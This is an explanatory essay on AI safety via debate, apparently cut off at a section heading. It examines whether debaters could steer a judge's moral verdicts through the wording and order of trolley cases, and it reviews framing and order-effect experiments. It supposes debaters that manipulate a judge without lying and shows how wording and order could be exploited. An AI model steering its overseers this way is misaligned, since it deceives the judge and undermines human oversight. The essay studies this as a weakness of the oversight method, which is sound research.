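# How AI debaters could steer a judge's intuitions through the framing and order of thought experiments

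## Debates that end in a judge's reaction to an imagined case

AI debate is a proposed method for training and supervising AI systems whose answers are too difficult for people to check directly. Two AI debaters argue for answers to the same question, and a judge, who may be a person or another AI model, reads the arguments and decides who won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, set out the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that two strong debaters, each looking for flaws in the other's argument, would let a judge reach correct verdicts on questions far beyond the judge's own ability.

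Debates on philosophical questions often end when one debater describes an imagined situation and the judge settles the point by finding it acceptable or appalling. Experiments show that such reactions can depend on how the situation is worded, how vividly it is described and which situation came before it. A debater rewarded for winning may therefore gain from how it presents a case as well as from its argument, and the size of that gain affects how much the verdict should be trusted.

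### The debate game

The simplest version has five steps.

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner, under an instruction such as to pick whichever debater said the most useful true thing.
5. The game is zero-sum: one debater's gain is the other's loss, so each aims only to raise its own chance of winning.

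The system would learn by playing against itself (self-play), as AlphaZero did at Go. After training, a user can stop at step 2 and take the answer.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on vacation. One debater, Alice, proposes Alaska, and the other, Bob, proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, Bob wins. The exchange deliberately leaves out nearly everything one could say about either place. All the possible arguments and replies form an enormous tree, and one debate follows a single path through it. If strong debaters chose the path, its outcome is evidence about how the rest of the tree would have gone.

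The scheme rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim holds, Irving and colleagues hope that training will lead to a point where each debater's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. They treat the claim as an empirical one, and it could easily hold for some kinds of questions and fail for others. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda, Jan Leike and colleagues call for evidence on whether it holds outside domains where a judge can easily check the facts.

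### What the judge can check

The claim is most convincing in arithmetic. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes, which a small range can illustrate. There are 25 primes up to 100. Suppose Alice says there are 26. She must then give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to 26. At least one is false, so Bob names a half with a false count. Alice divides that half, and Bob again picks a false part. After at most seven rounds, Alice is defending a claim about a single number, perhaps that 99 is prime, which the judge can check by dividing 99 by 3. Even a range far too long for anyone to count needs few extra rounds, because each round halves what is left.

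A dispute about a text can end even sooner. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving imagines a debate on quantum computing in which one side lies about the definition of NP, a standard class of computational problems. The opponent points to the Wikipedia entry, the judge reads it, and the side that lied loses. The judge doesn't need to understand the whole subject, only to follow the argument down to a fact that anyone can look up.

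Irving and colleagues also give a formal version, which replaces the human judge with H, a fast algorithm that reads a debate and outputs one bit. In a debate of two statements about a question q, Alice wins if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, if there is some statement x that H accepts whatever reply y Bob makes. With more turns the formula gets longer. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, optimal play settles any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem has a condition that is easy to pass over: for each problem, one may *choose* the judge. To count primes, one chooses an H that adds, subtracts and tests a number for primality, and this H returns the same bit however movingly a debater introduces the number 99. Nobody chooses H in this way when the judge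 is a person thinking about right and wrong. The statement x then includes the words of a story as well as its facts, and H may respond to both.

Suppose the question is whether it is wrong to kill one person as a means of saving five. The debaters can break it into smaller questions, such as whether killing is worse than letting die and whether rights outweigh the total good. But each answer is another moral claim, and a debater will usually argue for or against it by describing an imagined case in which it looks obviously right or obviously wrong. The judge can't look up whether the claim is true, so the debate ends with the judge's reaction to the case.

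In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Amanda Askell note that debate is useless when the judge has nothing to check, as when only the debaters have seen how a coin landed. In an ethical debate, the judge can at least consult their own reaction to an imagined case, but a debater wrote the text that produces that reaction. Debaters have less control over the evidence in the image game that Irving and colleagues built, in which two debaters dispute whether a hidden picture shows a cat or a dog and may each reveal one pixel. They choose which pixel to reveal but cannot change its colour.

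These debates also usually have no answer key, independent of the judge, to check the verdict against. Irving and Askell observe that debate is meant for questions like these, and that without a key nobody can measure whether it worked. Irving's partial remedy, in the Future of Life Institute interview, is to use questions where one feature of the right answer is clear. For example, it may be unclear how good a résumé is, but two résumés that differ only in the applicant's name should get the same verdict.

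Irving and colleagues, who proposed debate, wrote that one could believe in it for telling cats from dogs and still doubt it for complex moral questions. They asked whether argument would move people away from mistaken moral sentiments. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, restrict their argument to questions about AI research and exclude any that involve value judgements. In their design, human judges decide only the last sub-problem, after the debaters have narrowed the dispute. They expect a judge's random errors to average out over training, but they worry about systematic errors, for example from claims that play on biases or emotions. In an ethical debate, that last sub-problem tends to depend on the judge's feelings.

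### Intuitions as evidence

Philosophers based arguments on imagined situations long before anyone thought of AI debate. Such a situation is called a thought experiment, or a case for short, and the judgment it prompts before any explicit reasoning is called an intuition. In *Intuition and Its Critics*, Stich and Tobia trace the modern use of "intuition" to Noam Chomsky's linguistics, where it refers to a speaker's immediate judgment of whether a new sentence sounds grammatical. Philosophers saw that their own practice was similar and borrowed the term.

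In Plato's *Theaetetus*, a skilled speaker persuades a jury of the truth about a crime that only an eyewitness could know about. The jury now has a true belief. A reader who immediately feels that the jury still does not *know* what happened has a counterexample to the theory that knowledge is simply true belief. Jennifer Nagel's *Epistemic Intuitions* (2007) uses the story to raise the question of whether the reader's response reveals something about knowledge itself or only about the reader's concept of it.

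Stich and Tobia find that some philosophers use intuitions as evidence about knowledge itself, or what is really permissible, while others use them as evidence about a person's concepts. The first use assumes that what people find intuitive is likely to be true, and nobody has a good account of why it would be. The link between intuitions and concepts is easier to explain, because having a concept disposes someone to apply it in line with its content. Debate could aim at either target. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* aims at human values, roughly what people would choose after suitable reflection, and leaves open whether anything is good in a universal sense. That makes the assumption about intuitions more modest, but the reaction still has to come from the judge's values and not from incidental details of how the case is presented.

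According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017), some philosophers deny that their discipline uses intuitions as a primary source of evidence. They may be right about philosophy, but a debate still depends on intuition if the judge decides it by reacting to an imagined case.

### Switch and Footbridge

The best-known cases in ethics grew out of *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967). Foot observed that people have strong intuitions about particular cases without seeing the principles behind them, and proposed to find those principles by comparing parallel cases. In one, the driver of a runaway tram must steer onto either a track with five workers or a track with one. In the other, rioters will kill five hostages unless a magistrate frames and executes an innocent man. In both cases, one death would save five lives, yet most people would steer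 toward the one worker and are appalled at the execution.

In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) replaced the driver with a passer-by and the magistrate with a person on a bridge. The two resulting cases are now usually called Switch and Footbridge.

*Switch.* A runaway trolley is heading for five people who cannot get off the track in time. You are standing beside a switch. If you throw it, the trolley will turn onto a side track, where it will kill one person. If you do nothing, the five will die. Is it permissible to throw the switch?

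In *Footbridge*, a runaway trolley is heading for five people who cannot get off the track in time. You are on a footbridge over the track, next to a very large man. If you push him off, he will land in front of the trolley and die, and his weight will stop it. If you do nothing, the five will die. Is it permissible to push him?

Most people answer yes to Switch and no to Footbridge. One explanation is the doctrine of double effect, which Foot examined and eventually set aside. It holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm they foresee but do not intend, even when it would be wrong to intend that harm as an end or a means. The death in Switch is a side effect of diverting the trolley, while the plan in Footbridge requires the man's body to stop it.

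Thomson considered a test for this difference: an agent uses one person to save five only if the rescue would have failed had that person vanished just beforehand. The five in Switch would still be saved, but the five in Footbridge would die, as would the five patients in Thomson's Transplant, where a surgeon could cut up one healthy visitor for organs. Thomson then described a problem case for the test, a variant of Switch called the Loop. The side track curves back towards the five, and the trolley would hit them if the body of the one heavy person on that track did not stop it. The rescue therefore depends on that person, but Thomson still thought it permissible to turn the trolley, since an extra stretch of track could hardly make a major moral difference. Thomson looked to rights for a better explanation: toppling someone off a bridge violates a right of that person even if no trolley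 comes, and turning a trolley onto another track does not.

### One debate, told two ways

These cases could come up in a debate about whether it is wrong to kill one person as a means of saving five. Alice argues that it is wrong, and Bob argues that it is sometimes permissible. Each debater chooses which cases to present, how to word them and what order to put them in.

Alice opens with Footbridge, where the judge will probably recoil, and then adds Transplant. To explain both reactions, Alice proposes the principle that nobody may use a person's death as a tool. Alice then applies this principle to the Loop, where a person's body also has to stop the trolley, and concludes that turning the trolley must be wrong.

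Suppose an AI debater, Bob, wants to convince a judge that killing someone as a means is sometimes permissible. He starts with Switch, in which turning a trolley onto a side track saves five people but kills one. The judge agrees that turning the trolley is permissible. Bob then presents Loop, which adds a stretch of track leading from the side track back to the five, so the trolley would still kill them if it didn't hit the one person and stop. He argues that a few extra metres of track surely cannot make a permissible act forbidden. Since the one person's death in Loop is a means of saving the five, he concludes that killing as a means is sometimes permissible.

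Both lines of argument are reasonable, and neither contains a false statement. Both lead to the Loop, which resembles Footbridge in what the plan needs and Switch in what the agent physically does. A judge may see the Loop quite differently depending on which argument came first. Irving and colleagues suggest a check that applies here, which is to ask for the judge's opinion after each statement. If every new statement still swings that opinion at the end of the debate, the method is not working.

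The debaters also choose the words used to describe a case. In Thomson's Footbridge, the agent gives the man "a little shove". Alice would prefer to say that the agent hurls a stranger to his death. In *Moral Dilemmas and the "Trolley Problem"*, Greene asks whether one may turn the trolley in Switch and "prevent five deaths at the cost of one", a phrase that would suit Bob.

Presentation means the aspects of how a debater describes a case that can vary without changing its relevant facts, including wording, order, detail and the options listed. A 2025 New Statesman column remarks that the fat man of Footbridge has lately become a man with a heavy backpack. His weight still stops the trolley, so only the presentation differs. The boundary is less clear when Thomson imagines toppling the man by wobbling the handrail he leans on. She judges this no better than a shove, but someone who thinks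 physical contact matters morally would call it a different case.

A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by describing the same facts in different words. For example, a judge might approve of diverting the trolley in Switch when it is described as saving five people but reject it when it is described as killing one, although both versions say that five people live and one dies. An order effect is a change in judgment about a case caused by the case read before it, as when a judge accepts diverting the trolley in Loop after reading Switch but would have rejected it after reading Footbridge. Philosophers dispute whether every such change is a mistake.

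A debater steers when it chooses a presentation because it moves the judge, without giving the judge a reason. Bob may put Switch before the Loop to argue that the extra track is irrelevant, which gives the judge a reason that Alice can attack. Bob is steering if he uses the same order only because it has tended to win, and offers no argument from one case to the other. Either way, the judge reads two accurate descriptions followed by a question. Alice has no lie to refute, so the founding claim of debate, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, does not cover steering of this kind.

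## How the wording of a case changes the verdict

Steering helps a debater only if wording shifts people's judgments enough to change who wins. For more than forty years, psychologists have measured the effect of wording, usually by giving two groups the same facts in different words and comparing their answers.

### Lives saved and lives lost

In the best-known experiment, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease outbreak expected to kill 600 people. Two programmes could fight it, one with a certain result and one a gamble. One group read the results described as lives saved, and another as lives lost.

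| | Lives saved (152 people) | Lives lost (155 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Certain programme | 200 people will be saved: 72% chose it | 400 people will die: 22% chose it |
| Gamble | A one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody: 28% chose it | A one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 die: 78% chose it |

If 200 of the 600 live, then 400 die, so both groups faced the same choice. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. Andow (2017), in *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?*, repeated the experiment online with 98 people in the UK. Among those who read about saving people, 66% chose the certain programme, compared with 19.6% of those who read about deaths.

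The disease problem differs from an ethical debate because it depends on attitudes to risk, which the trolley cases don't involve. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, tested framing on moral dilemmas in which one set of people or another had to die. Half the participants read a "Kill" wording and half a "Save" wording, with identical outcomes, and the wording strongly influenced their answers. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) reports that in Switch, people were more willing to pull the lever when the choice was worded as saving the five than when it was worded as killing the one. Petrinovich and O'Neill also tested the order of cases, and cautioned that the effects they found were not always large and did not always appear.

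*Framing Effect in the Trolley Problem and Footbridge Dilemma* reports a later experiment in which 591 undergraduates judged either Switch or Footbridge, worded positively, neutrally or negatively, with five or fifteen workers at risk. The wording again affected their judgments.

Demaree-Cotton leaves both the disease problem and the Kill/Save experiment out of her survey of moral framing effects because participants had to choose a course of action, not judge whether it was right. The objection is fair, since someone might throw the switch and still think it wrong, and the judge of an ethics debate has to make a moral judgment.

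The word used in a moral question can also change the verdict. In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, online participants read 15 short stories and judged the acts using one of four adjectives. They called acts "wrong" or "inappropriate" more readily than "forbidden" or "blameworthy". These words differ in meaning, so this isn't a pure framing effect, but a debater can still exploit the difference.

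### "You" and "John"

A case can also put the reader in the story or leave the decision to somebody else. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, used a story by the philosopher Bernard Williams in which a traveller comes upon soldiers who are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free the rest if the traveller shoots one captive. Some participants read a version in which the traveller was "you", and others read one in which the traveller was "Jim". They then said whether the traveller had a moral obligation to shoot.

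In a Switch experiment by Nadelhoffer and Feltz at Florida State University, 43 undergraduates read about "you" at the switch and 42 read about "John" (Experimental Philosophy Blog, 2013). Tobia and colleagues later gave the same two texts to 49 professional philosophers.

| Question | Participants | Yes, for "you" | Yes, for "Jim" or "John" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the traveller shoot one captive? | 40 undergraduates | 19% | 53% |
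| Must the traveller shoot one captive? | 62 philosophers | 36% | 9% |
| May the bystander throw the switch? | 85 undergraduates | 65% | 90% |
| May the bystander throw the switch? | 49 philosophers | 89% | 64% |

Students approved of the killing more often when somebody else had to do it, while philosophers approved more often when they had to do it themselves. All four differences were statistically significant at the 5% level, but the samples are small. The student figures for the captives correspond to 4 of 21 people and 10 of 19, and with one more yes among the 21, that difference would not have been significant.

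Demaree-Cotton doubts that this is a framing effect. Readers know a good deal about their own motives and abilities and nothing about Jim's, so using "you" instead of "Jim" may change the morally relevant facts. Tobia and colleagues reply that anyone who defends philosophers in this way must show that philosophers think they are better motivated than Jim, and that they are right. The reversal makes the defence harder still, because students would have to learn something from the word "you" that counts against killing, while philosophers learn something that counts in favour.

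Training in philosophy evidently doesn't remove every effect of wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that framing effects were no smaller even among people with high academic expertise. However, Wiegmann and Horvath, quoted in the lecture slides *Framing Effects*, say that expert ethicists have an advantage over laypeople on some well-known biases.

### Judging what counts

Participants in all these experiments gave an overall verdict. Some philosophers, following W. D. Ross, put more trust in judgments about whether a fact counts for or against an act at all. A person may be unsure whether to turn the trolley but sure that the bystander's death counts against turning it. The philosopher Stratton-Lake predicted that wording and order would not affect these judgments of moral relevance, and Andow tested that prediction.

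In two experiments with about 200 people each, Andow varied whether "you" or "Abigail" had to act in trolley cases. Participants rated how much they agreed that the bystander's death counted against acting and that saving the five counted in favour. The change of person made no detectable difference to either rating.

In Andow's experiment on the disease problem, 98 participants chose a programme and then rated four such statements. Three of the ratings hardly changed with the wording, but 92% agreed that 400 people "dying" counted against the certain programme, compared with 74% for 400 people "not being saved". Their choice of programme had shifted by 46 percentage points between wordings.

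So judgments of relevance seem steadier than verdicts, but the data are mixed. About a quarter of the people in one trolley experiment did not agree that an innocent bystander's death counted against an act that would cause it. In the other experiment, roughly one in five said a consideration counted in Switch or in a version of Footbridge but not in both, although it was present in both cases. Some participants may have been answering a different question, such as whether the act was permissible overall. A follow-up by Dabbagh (2021) found significantly higher agreement with statements of this kind.

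This is only partly reassuring for a debate. Alice and Bob could get a judge to agree, under almost any wording, that one death counts against turning the trolley and five rescues count in favour. But they disagree about how to weigh the two, and wording affects that judgment.

### How large the effect is

*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Each experiment compared a positive description, such as lives saved, with a negative one, such as lives lost. When separate groups read the two wordings, their average answers differed by half a standard deviation on average (d = 0.50, 95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.57). The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers vary.

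The published record probably exaggerates the effect of wording. Small experiments with weak results were largely missing from it, and many results were right at the threshold of statistical significance. When McDonald and colleagues filled in 93 hypothetical missing results to balance the record, the estimated effect fell to 0.22.

Turning d into a share of people takes an assumption. Suppose that each person approves of an act to some degree, that these degrees follow a bell curve, and that a person answers yes above some fixed point. If a new wording raises everyone's approval by d standard deviations, the share who say yes goes from p to

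Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + d),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If 50% approve under the less favourable wording, then 59% approve under the better one when d = 0.22, and 69% when d = 0.50. Where only 10% approved to begin with, the better wording brings the figure to 14% or 22%. By the same conversion, Tversky and Kahneman's original result comes to about d = 1.35. Experiments that reused their problem unchanged averaged 0.55, so the famous percentages are a poor guide to what a change of wording usually achieves.

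The effects also vary widely between experiments. McDonald and colleagues estimate the variance of the true effects at 0.10 (τ²), a standard deviation of about 0.32, and attribute about 80% of the variation in results to real differences rather than chance (I²). Before any correction for missing studies, about two-thirds of true effects should therefore lie between 0.18 and 0.82, enough to raise approval from 50% to between 57% and 79%. A debater who can try out many wordings could choose one with an above-average effect.

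It isn't clear how much of this carries over to trolley cases. Of 243 effect sizes in one of the comparisons, 116 came from the disease problem and 91 from variants of it. The other 36 average only about 0.3, again before correction, if each is weighted equally, which is crude. But the effect was about as large for students as for other people, and it was not significantly smaller when no lives were at stake.

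The share of people whose answers depend on the wording can be larger than the change in the share who approve. Demaree-Cotton treats the gap between two groups as the chance that the wording decided a given person's answer, and McDonald and colleagues object to this. A rise in approval from 50% to 59% might mean that nine people in a hundred changed their minds, or that fifteen moved towards approval and six moved away. Researchers have to show both wordings to the same people to find out which happened. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four kinds of framing effect and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. A debater who faces one unfamiliar judge, though, needs to know only the net change, because that is how much the wording raises the chance of a favourable reaction.

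In *Reliable but not home free*, Andow argues that framing can change how strongly people hold an intuition even when the intuition itself stays the same. A debater's wording might therefore lower a judge's confidence without changing the verdict, and a less confident judge may be easier to persuade with the next argument.

### Why wording has this effect

Tversky and Kahneman explain the disease problem by proposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life saved or lost counts for less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that saving n lives has a value of √n. Saving 200 for certain is then worth 14.1 and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth 8.2, so the certain programme looks better. If n deaths have a value of −√n, 400 certain deaths come to −20 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths comes to −16.3, so the gamble looks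 better. The words "saved" and "die" set the reference point, which determines which programme people prefer.

Loss aversion, a separate part of the same theory, means that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Loss aversion alone can't explain the disease problem, because doubling the weight of every loss gives −40 for the sure option and −32.7 for the gamble, so the gamble still ranks higher. It could matter more in Switch, where nobody gambles, because a text about killing presents the one death as a loss that the reader inflicts, while a text about saving emphasizes the gain.

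Another explanation is that wording directs attention. Readers told that 200 people will be saved may think less about the 400 who die, because the statement doesn't mention them. Andow's ratings fit this explanation better than one based on risk, since the wording changed how much weight people gave the 400 deaths but not how they saw the gamble. Andow wants more research before drawing that conclusion. In a trolley case, changing the wording from saving to killing shifts attention from the five people to the one.

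Petko Kusev and colleagues rewrote trolley problems to state what each choice would do to the five people and to the one. This made participants more willing to sacrifice the one, according to the Psychonomic Society's *When more information leads to greater willingness to sacrifice*. The usual wording may have led people to overlook part of the outcome. The added detail may also have removed real doubt about what would happen.

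Readers may have such doubts because they draw inferences from a speaker's choice of words. Someone who hears that "200 people will be saved" might take it to mean that at least 200 will be saved, and that the others may or may not be. On that reading, the two descriptions of the certain programme are not equivalent, and it makes sense to prefer the one about saving. McDonald and colleagues call this reply controversial and think it needs checking case by case. A debater can invite the inference without saying anything false.

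*Framing Effects* quotes a stronger conclusion that Kahneman later drew about some of these cases: "our moral intuitions are about descriptions, not about substance". If that is right, a debate may be unable to uncover a judge's reaction to the bare facts because no such reaction exists.

### One case in two wordings

Alice and Bob both need the judge's reaction to the Loop. Alice, who wants the judge to find it wrong to turn the trolley, might put the case like this:

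> A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. You can flip a switch to send it down a side track into a heavy man, killing him. The side track curves back towards the five, and only hitting him will stop the trolley from reaching them. If you leave the switch alone, the five will die and he will live.

Bob, who wants the opposite verdict, might write:

> Five people are in the path of a runaway trolley. You can save them by turning it onto a side track. The side track curves back towards the five, but a heavy man on that track would stop the trolley before it reached them. If you turn the trolley, the five will survive and he will not. If you leave the switch alone, he will be the only survivor.

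Both texts describe the same deaths, the same survivors and the same role for the man's body, but Alice's says that "you" kill and Bob's says that "you" save. Going by the Kill/Save results, judges should be more likely to answer "wrong" after reading Alice's text and "permissible" after reading Bob's. If half of all judges would approve of turning the trolley after reading Alice's text, the pooled estimates suggest that between 59% and 69% would approve after reading Bob's. The same effect would help Bob much less in Footbridge, where few people approve to begin with, so debaters gain the most from wording in cases that divide opinion.

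Whether to change the word "you" also depends on the judge. If the judge resembles the students, Bob should write about "John" and Alice should keep "you". If the judge is a philosopher, each should do the opposite. Alice would also do better to ask whether turning the trolley is "wrong", and Bob to ask whether it is "forbidden". It is unknown whether the effects of such changes add up. Demaree-Cotton found no research on how several framing effects combine, and McDonald and colleagues still listed the question as open seven years later.

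## How the order of cases changes the verdict

A debater can change what the judge reads just before a case without changing the case itself. Bob wants the judge to read the Loop right after Switch, while Alice wants it read right after Footbridge. Psychologists and philosophers have tested the effect of order by giving different groups the same cases in different orders. They have repeatedly found one order effect in ethics, but the best-known one in the theory of knowledge has mostly failed to replicate.

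### Switch before and after Footbridge

Petrinovich and O'Neill tested order as well as wording. They gave people a series of dilemmas that either began or ended with the one they expected people to accept most readily. One series consisted of Switch, then a case in which a brain scan would save five dying people but kill the healthy person scanned, then a version of Transplant. Participants rated their agreement with acting on a scale from −5 to +5. Switch averaged 2.9 when it came first and 1.5 when it came last. Ratings of the other two cases hardly changed.

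Those averages come from a reanalysis in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments* (Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel, 2012). Petrinovich and O'Neill had found that order mattered only in a series made up entirely of runaway-trolley cases. Wiegmann and colleagues compared the cases one at a time and found at least one shift in each of the three series. Making many comparisons increases the chance of a false positive, so these shifts alone would be weak evidence. But every case that shifted was one that people tend to approve of, and its rating was lower when it followed a case that people approve of less.

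Other researchers found the same effect. Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello (2008) used only Switch and Footbridge. When people read Switch first, 94% found it acceptable to divert the trolley, compared with 78% when they had just read Footbridge. Approval of pushing the man was 46% in one order and 48% in the other. Lombrozo (2009), while studying people's explicit moral commitments, also found that Switch seemed less permissible after Footbridge. The philosopher Norcross noticed in class that most students approve of diverting the trolley if they hear Switch first, but considerably fewer do after hearing Transplant.

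Wiegmann and colleagues concluded from these results that a judgment shifts only if people normally approve of the act and have just condemned the act in another case. They also expected a larger shift when neighbouring cases were very similar. To test this, they put three intermediate cases between Footbridge and Switch, so that the differences between the two appeared gradually. In each case, an employee called Karl could save three railway workers, but a stranger would die as a result. Fifty people at the University of Göttingen judged all five cases, 25 in each order, and a separate group of 100 students judged one case each.

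| Share who approved of acting | Footbridge | Trap | Redirect | Run Over | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read one case only (20 people per case) | 20% | 60% | 70% | 90% | 85% |
| Started with Switch (25 people) | 24% | 48% | 60% | 68% | 68% |
| Started with Footbridge (25 people) | 20% | 20% | 28% | 28% | 32% |

Most people approved of diverting the train when Switch came first, but most disapproved when it came last. Of the 20 people who began by rejecting Footbridge, 17 also rejected Switch at the end. Among those who started with Switch, 17 approved of diverting the train, but 11 of them had switched to disapproving by the time they reached Footbridge.

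The exact size of the drop is uncertain. Two groups in the table judged Switch first, yet their approval differed by 17 percentage points, which shows how much groups of 20 or 25 people can vary by chance. The experiment also didn't test whether the gradual steps made the effect stronger, because nobody read Footbridge immediately before Switch.

Trap is an exception to the proposed rule. People rated it slightly negatively on average even when they read it alone, so under the rule, reading another case first should not have changed their rating. Yet approval fell to 20% when Footbridge came first. Wiegmann and colleagues therefore relaxed the rule so that people need not approve of the second act, as long as they normally condemn it less than the first.

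### Why the effect runs mostly one way

People who have just approved of Switch don't become more willing to push the man in Footbridge, though they should if people simply wanted to treat similar cases alike. Any explanation has to account for this asymmetry.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, attribute the order effect to people's wish to be consistent and the unequal strength of their intuitions about the two cases. Footbridge produces a strong emotional reaction, and Switch a weaker one. Someone who has first condemned the push can stay consistent by condemning the use of the switch as well, because the reaction to Switch is weak enough to override. Someone who has first approved of using the switch also wants to be consistent, but that wish can't overcome the revulsion at pushing a man to his death.

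Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel suggest another possibility, that people feel a need to justify forbidding an action but not permitting one. A reader who condemns the push may settle on a rough rule against killing innocent people and apply it to every later case, since an innocent person dies in all of them. A reader who approves of Switch may not form a rule at all.

Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014), in *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas*, focus instead on the causal structure of the cases. In Switch, diverting the trolley saves the people on the main track and kills the person on the side track through separate causal paths. If the trolley broke down just after turning, the people on the main track would still be safe and nobody would die. A reader can therefore think of the act mainly as saving or mainly as killing. In Footbridge, the push saves people by way of the man's death, so a reader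 can't think about the rescue without the killing, though they can think about the killing on its own.

On this account, a reader who sees Footbridge first is still focused on killing when they reach Switch, where that focus fits one of the two paths. A reader who sees Switch first is focused on saving, but Footbridge has no separate path for saving. The theory predicts that the verdict on the second case will shift when the focus from the first case fits it and people normally judge the two cases differently.

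Wiegmann and Waldmann tested the theory online with participants recruited in the UK, who rated whether the agent should act, from 1 ("certainly no") to 6 ("certainly yes"). In the most useful case they devised, PosPush, three people are standing on the track in front of a runaway train, and pushing them out of the way will save them. The train will then kill one person further down the track, whom their bodies would otherwise have protected. As in Footbridge, the agent pushes people, three live and one dies, but in PosPush the push itself saves the three.

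| Case judged | Other case in the pair | Average when read first | Average when read second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Footbridge | 4.40 | 3.51 |
| Footbridge | Switch | 2.40 | 2.45 |
| Switch | PosPush | 4.28 | 4.69 |
| PosPush | Switch | 4.87 | 4.75 |
| PosPush | Footbridge | 4.27 | 4.34 |
| Footbridge | PosPush | 2.08 | 2.20 |

Reading Footbridge first lowered people's ratings of Switch but not of PosPush, although the two cases get fairly similar ratings when each is read first. A wish for consistency doesn't easily explain this, at least if consistency means giving the same verdict on acts with the same outcomes. The result also counts against the idea that Footbridge just leaves people with a bad feeling, since that feeling should have affected PosPush too. A defender of the consistency account could reply that people feel more strongly about PosPush than their ratings suggest.

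Another experiment tested whether judgments of Switch shift only because people are less sure about them. With 1,000 lives at stake instead of three, Footbridge averaged 3.08, close to the middle of the scale, and Switch averaged 4.94. Switch still fell to 3.66 when it came after Footbridge, while Footbridge rose only to 3.37 when it came after Switch, which was not a significant change. If uncertainty made a judgment easier to shift, Footbridge should have shifted more than Switch.

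Wiegmann and Waldmann also asked people to rate each act on a scale from killing (1) to saving (6). Switch scored 3.95 when it came first and 3.13 after Footbridge, while the scores for Footbridge and PosPush did not depend on order. This supports the theory, although people might have rated diverting the train closer to killing because they had come to disapprove of it, without their focus shifting first.

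The causal account explains more of these results than rival accounts do. But Wiegmann and Waldmann limit it to cases of physical harm. They also have little evidence that one case can *raise* approval of another, because the rise in approval of Switch after PosPush was significant only on a one-tailed test.

### How far the effect reaches

The order of Switch and Footbridge probably matters more than a typical change of wording. In the standard units used above for wording, the drop in approval of Switch after Footbridge was d = 0.63 in Wiegmann and Waldmann's first experiment and 0.79 when they repeated it. Lanteri and colleagues' percentages convert to about 0.78. The pooled estimate for wording was 0.50, or 0.22 after correction for missing studies. The figures for order include no such correction.

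The effect also occurs outside trolley cases. Wiegmann and Waldmann wrote three further stories, each with a version that resembles Switch and one that resembles Footbridge. In one story, a shark threatens three people. In the milder version, a bystander can make a noise that sends it towards a fourth person swimming elsewhere. In the harsher version, the bystander can shoot someone on the pier, who will fall into the water and be eaten. The other stories involve a burning house and poisonous gas in a hospital. Across the three stories, approval of the milder version fell from 3.87 to 3.33 when a harsher version came first (d = 0.38), while approval of the harsher versions didn't change significantly with order.

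The two cases did not have to come from the same story. Reading about the shooting on the pier could lower approval of diverting the gas in the hospital, and the experiment found no significant difference between matched and mixed pairs. A debater may therefore be able to use a quite different story with the right causal structure instead of a near copy of the disputed case, which a judge might recognize as a set-up.

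### The Loop

Alice and Bob both need the Loop case. Thomson used it to challenge the doctrine of double effect, and her challenge works only if turning the trolley seems permissible. In *Putting the Trolley in Order*, Liao, Wiegmann and colleagues (2011) found that people's intuitions about the Loop vary with the context in which they consider it. They argue that this undermines using those intuitions as evidence.

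The philosopher Mike Otsuka had already wondered whether philosophers accept turning the trolley in the Loop because they first met it in Thomson's work, alongside Switch. Otsuka quotes this suggestion in a comment on Schwitzgebel (2012), *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, a blog post about the experiments with Cushman. In a lecture course, Otsuka presented a case like Footbridge, then a looping case, before introducing Switch. In a show of hands, most of the students who offered an opinion thought it wrong to kill the one person in the looping case. Otsuka also looked at responses to the first case each person saw in Marc Hauser's online Moral Sense Test, where opinion was evenly split on a case much like Thomson's Loop.

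A show of hands is weak evidence, since students can see how others vote and no second class heard the cases in the other order. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also took a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem and found no strong relation between the order in which an author presents the cases and the view the author defends.

Wiegmann and Waldmann's theory suggests that the debater arguing against turning the trolley has more to gain from the order of cases. In the Loop, as in Footbridge, the five survive only because the trolley hits the man, killing him. If the theory is right, reading Footbridge first should lower approval of turning the trolley in the Loop, and reading Switch first should not raise it. The figures for Trap, another case that divides opinion, fit this pattern. Approval was 60% when people read it alone, 48% when they had started with Switch, and 20% straight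 after Footbridge.

That would favour Alice, but the prediction assumes that the judge has followed the causal structure of the Loop. A judge who thinks of the Loop as Switch with some extra track may react to it as they would to Switch, and Bob's argument that a few metres of track cannot matter encourages the judge to think of it that way.

### From cases to principles

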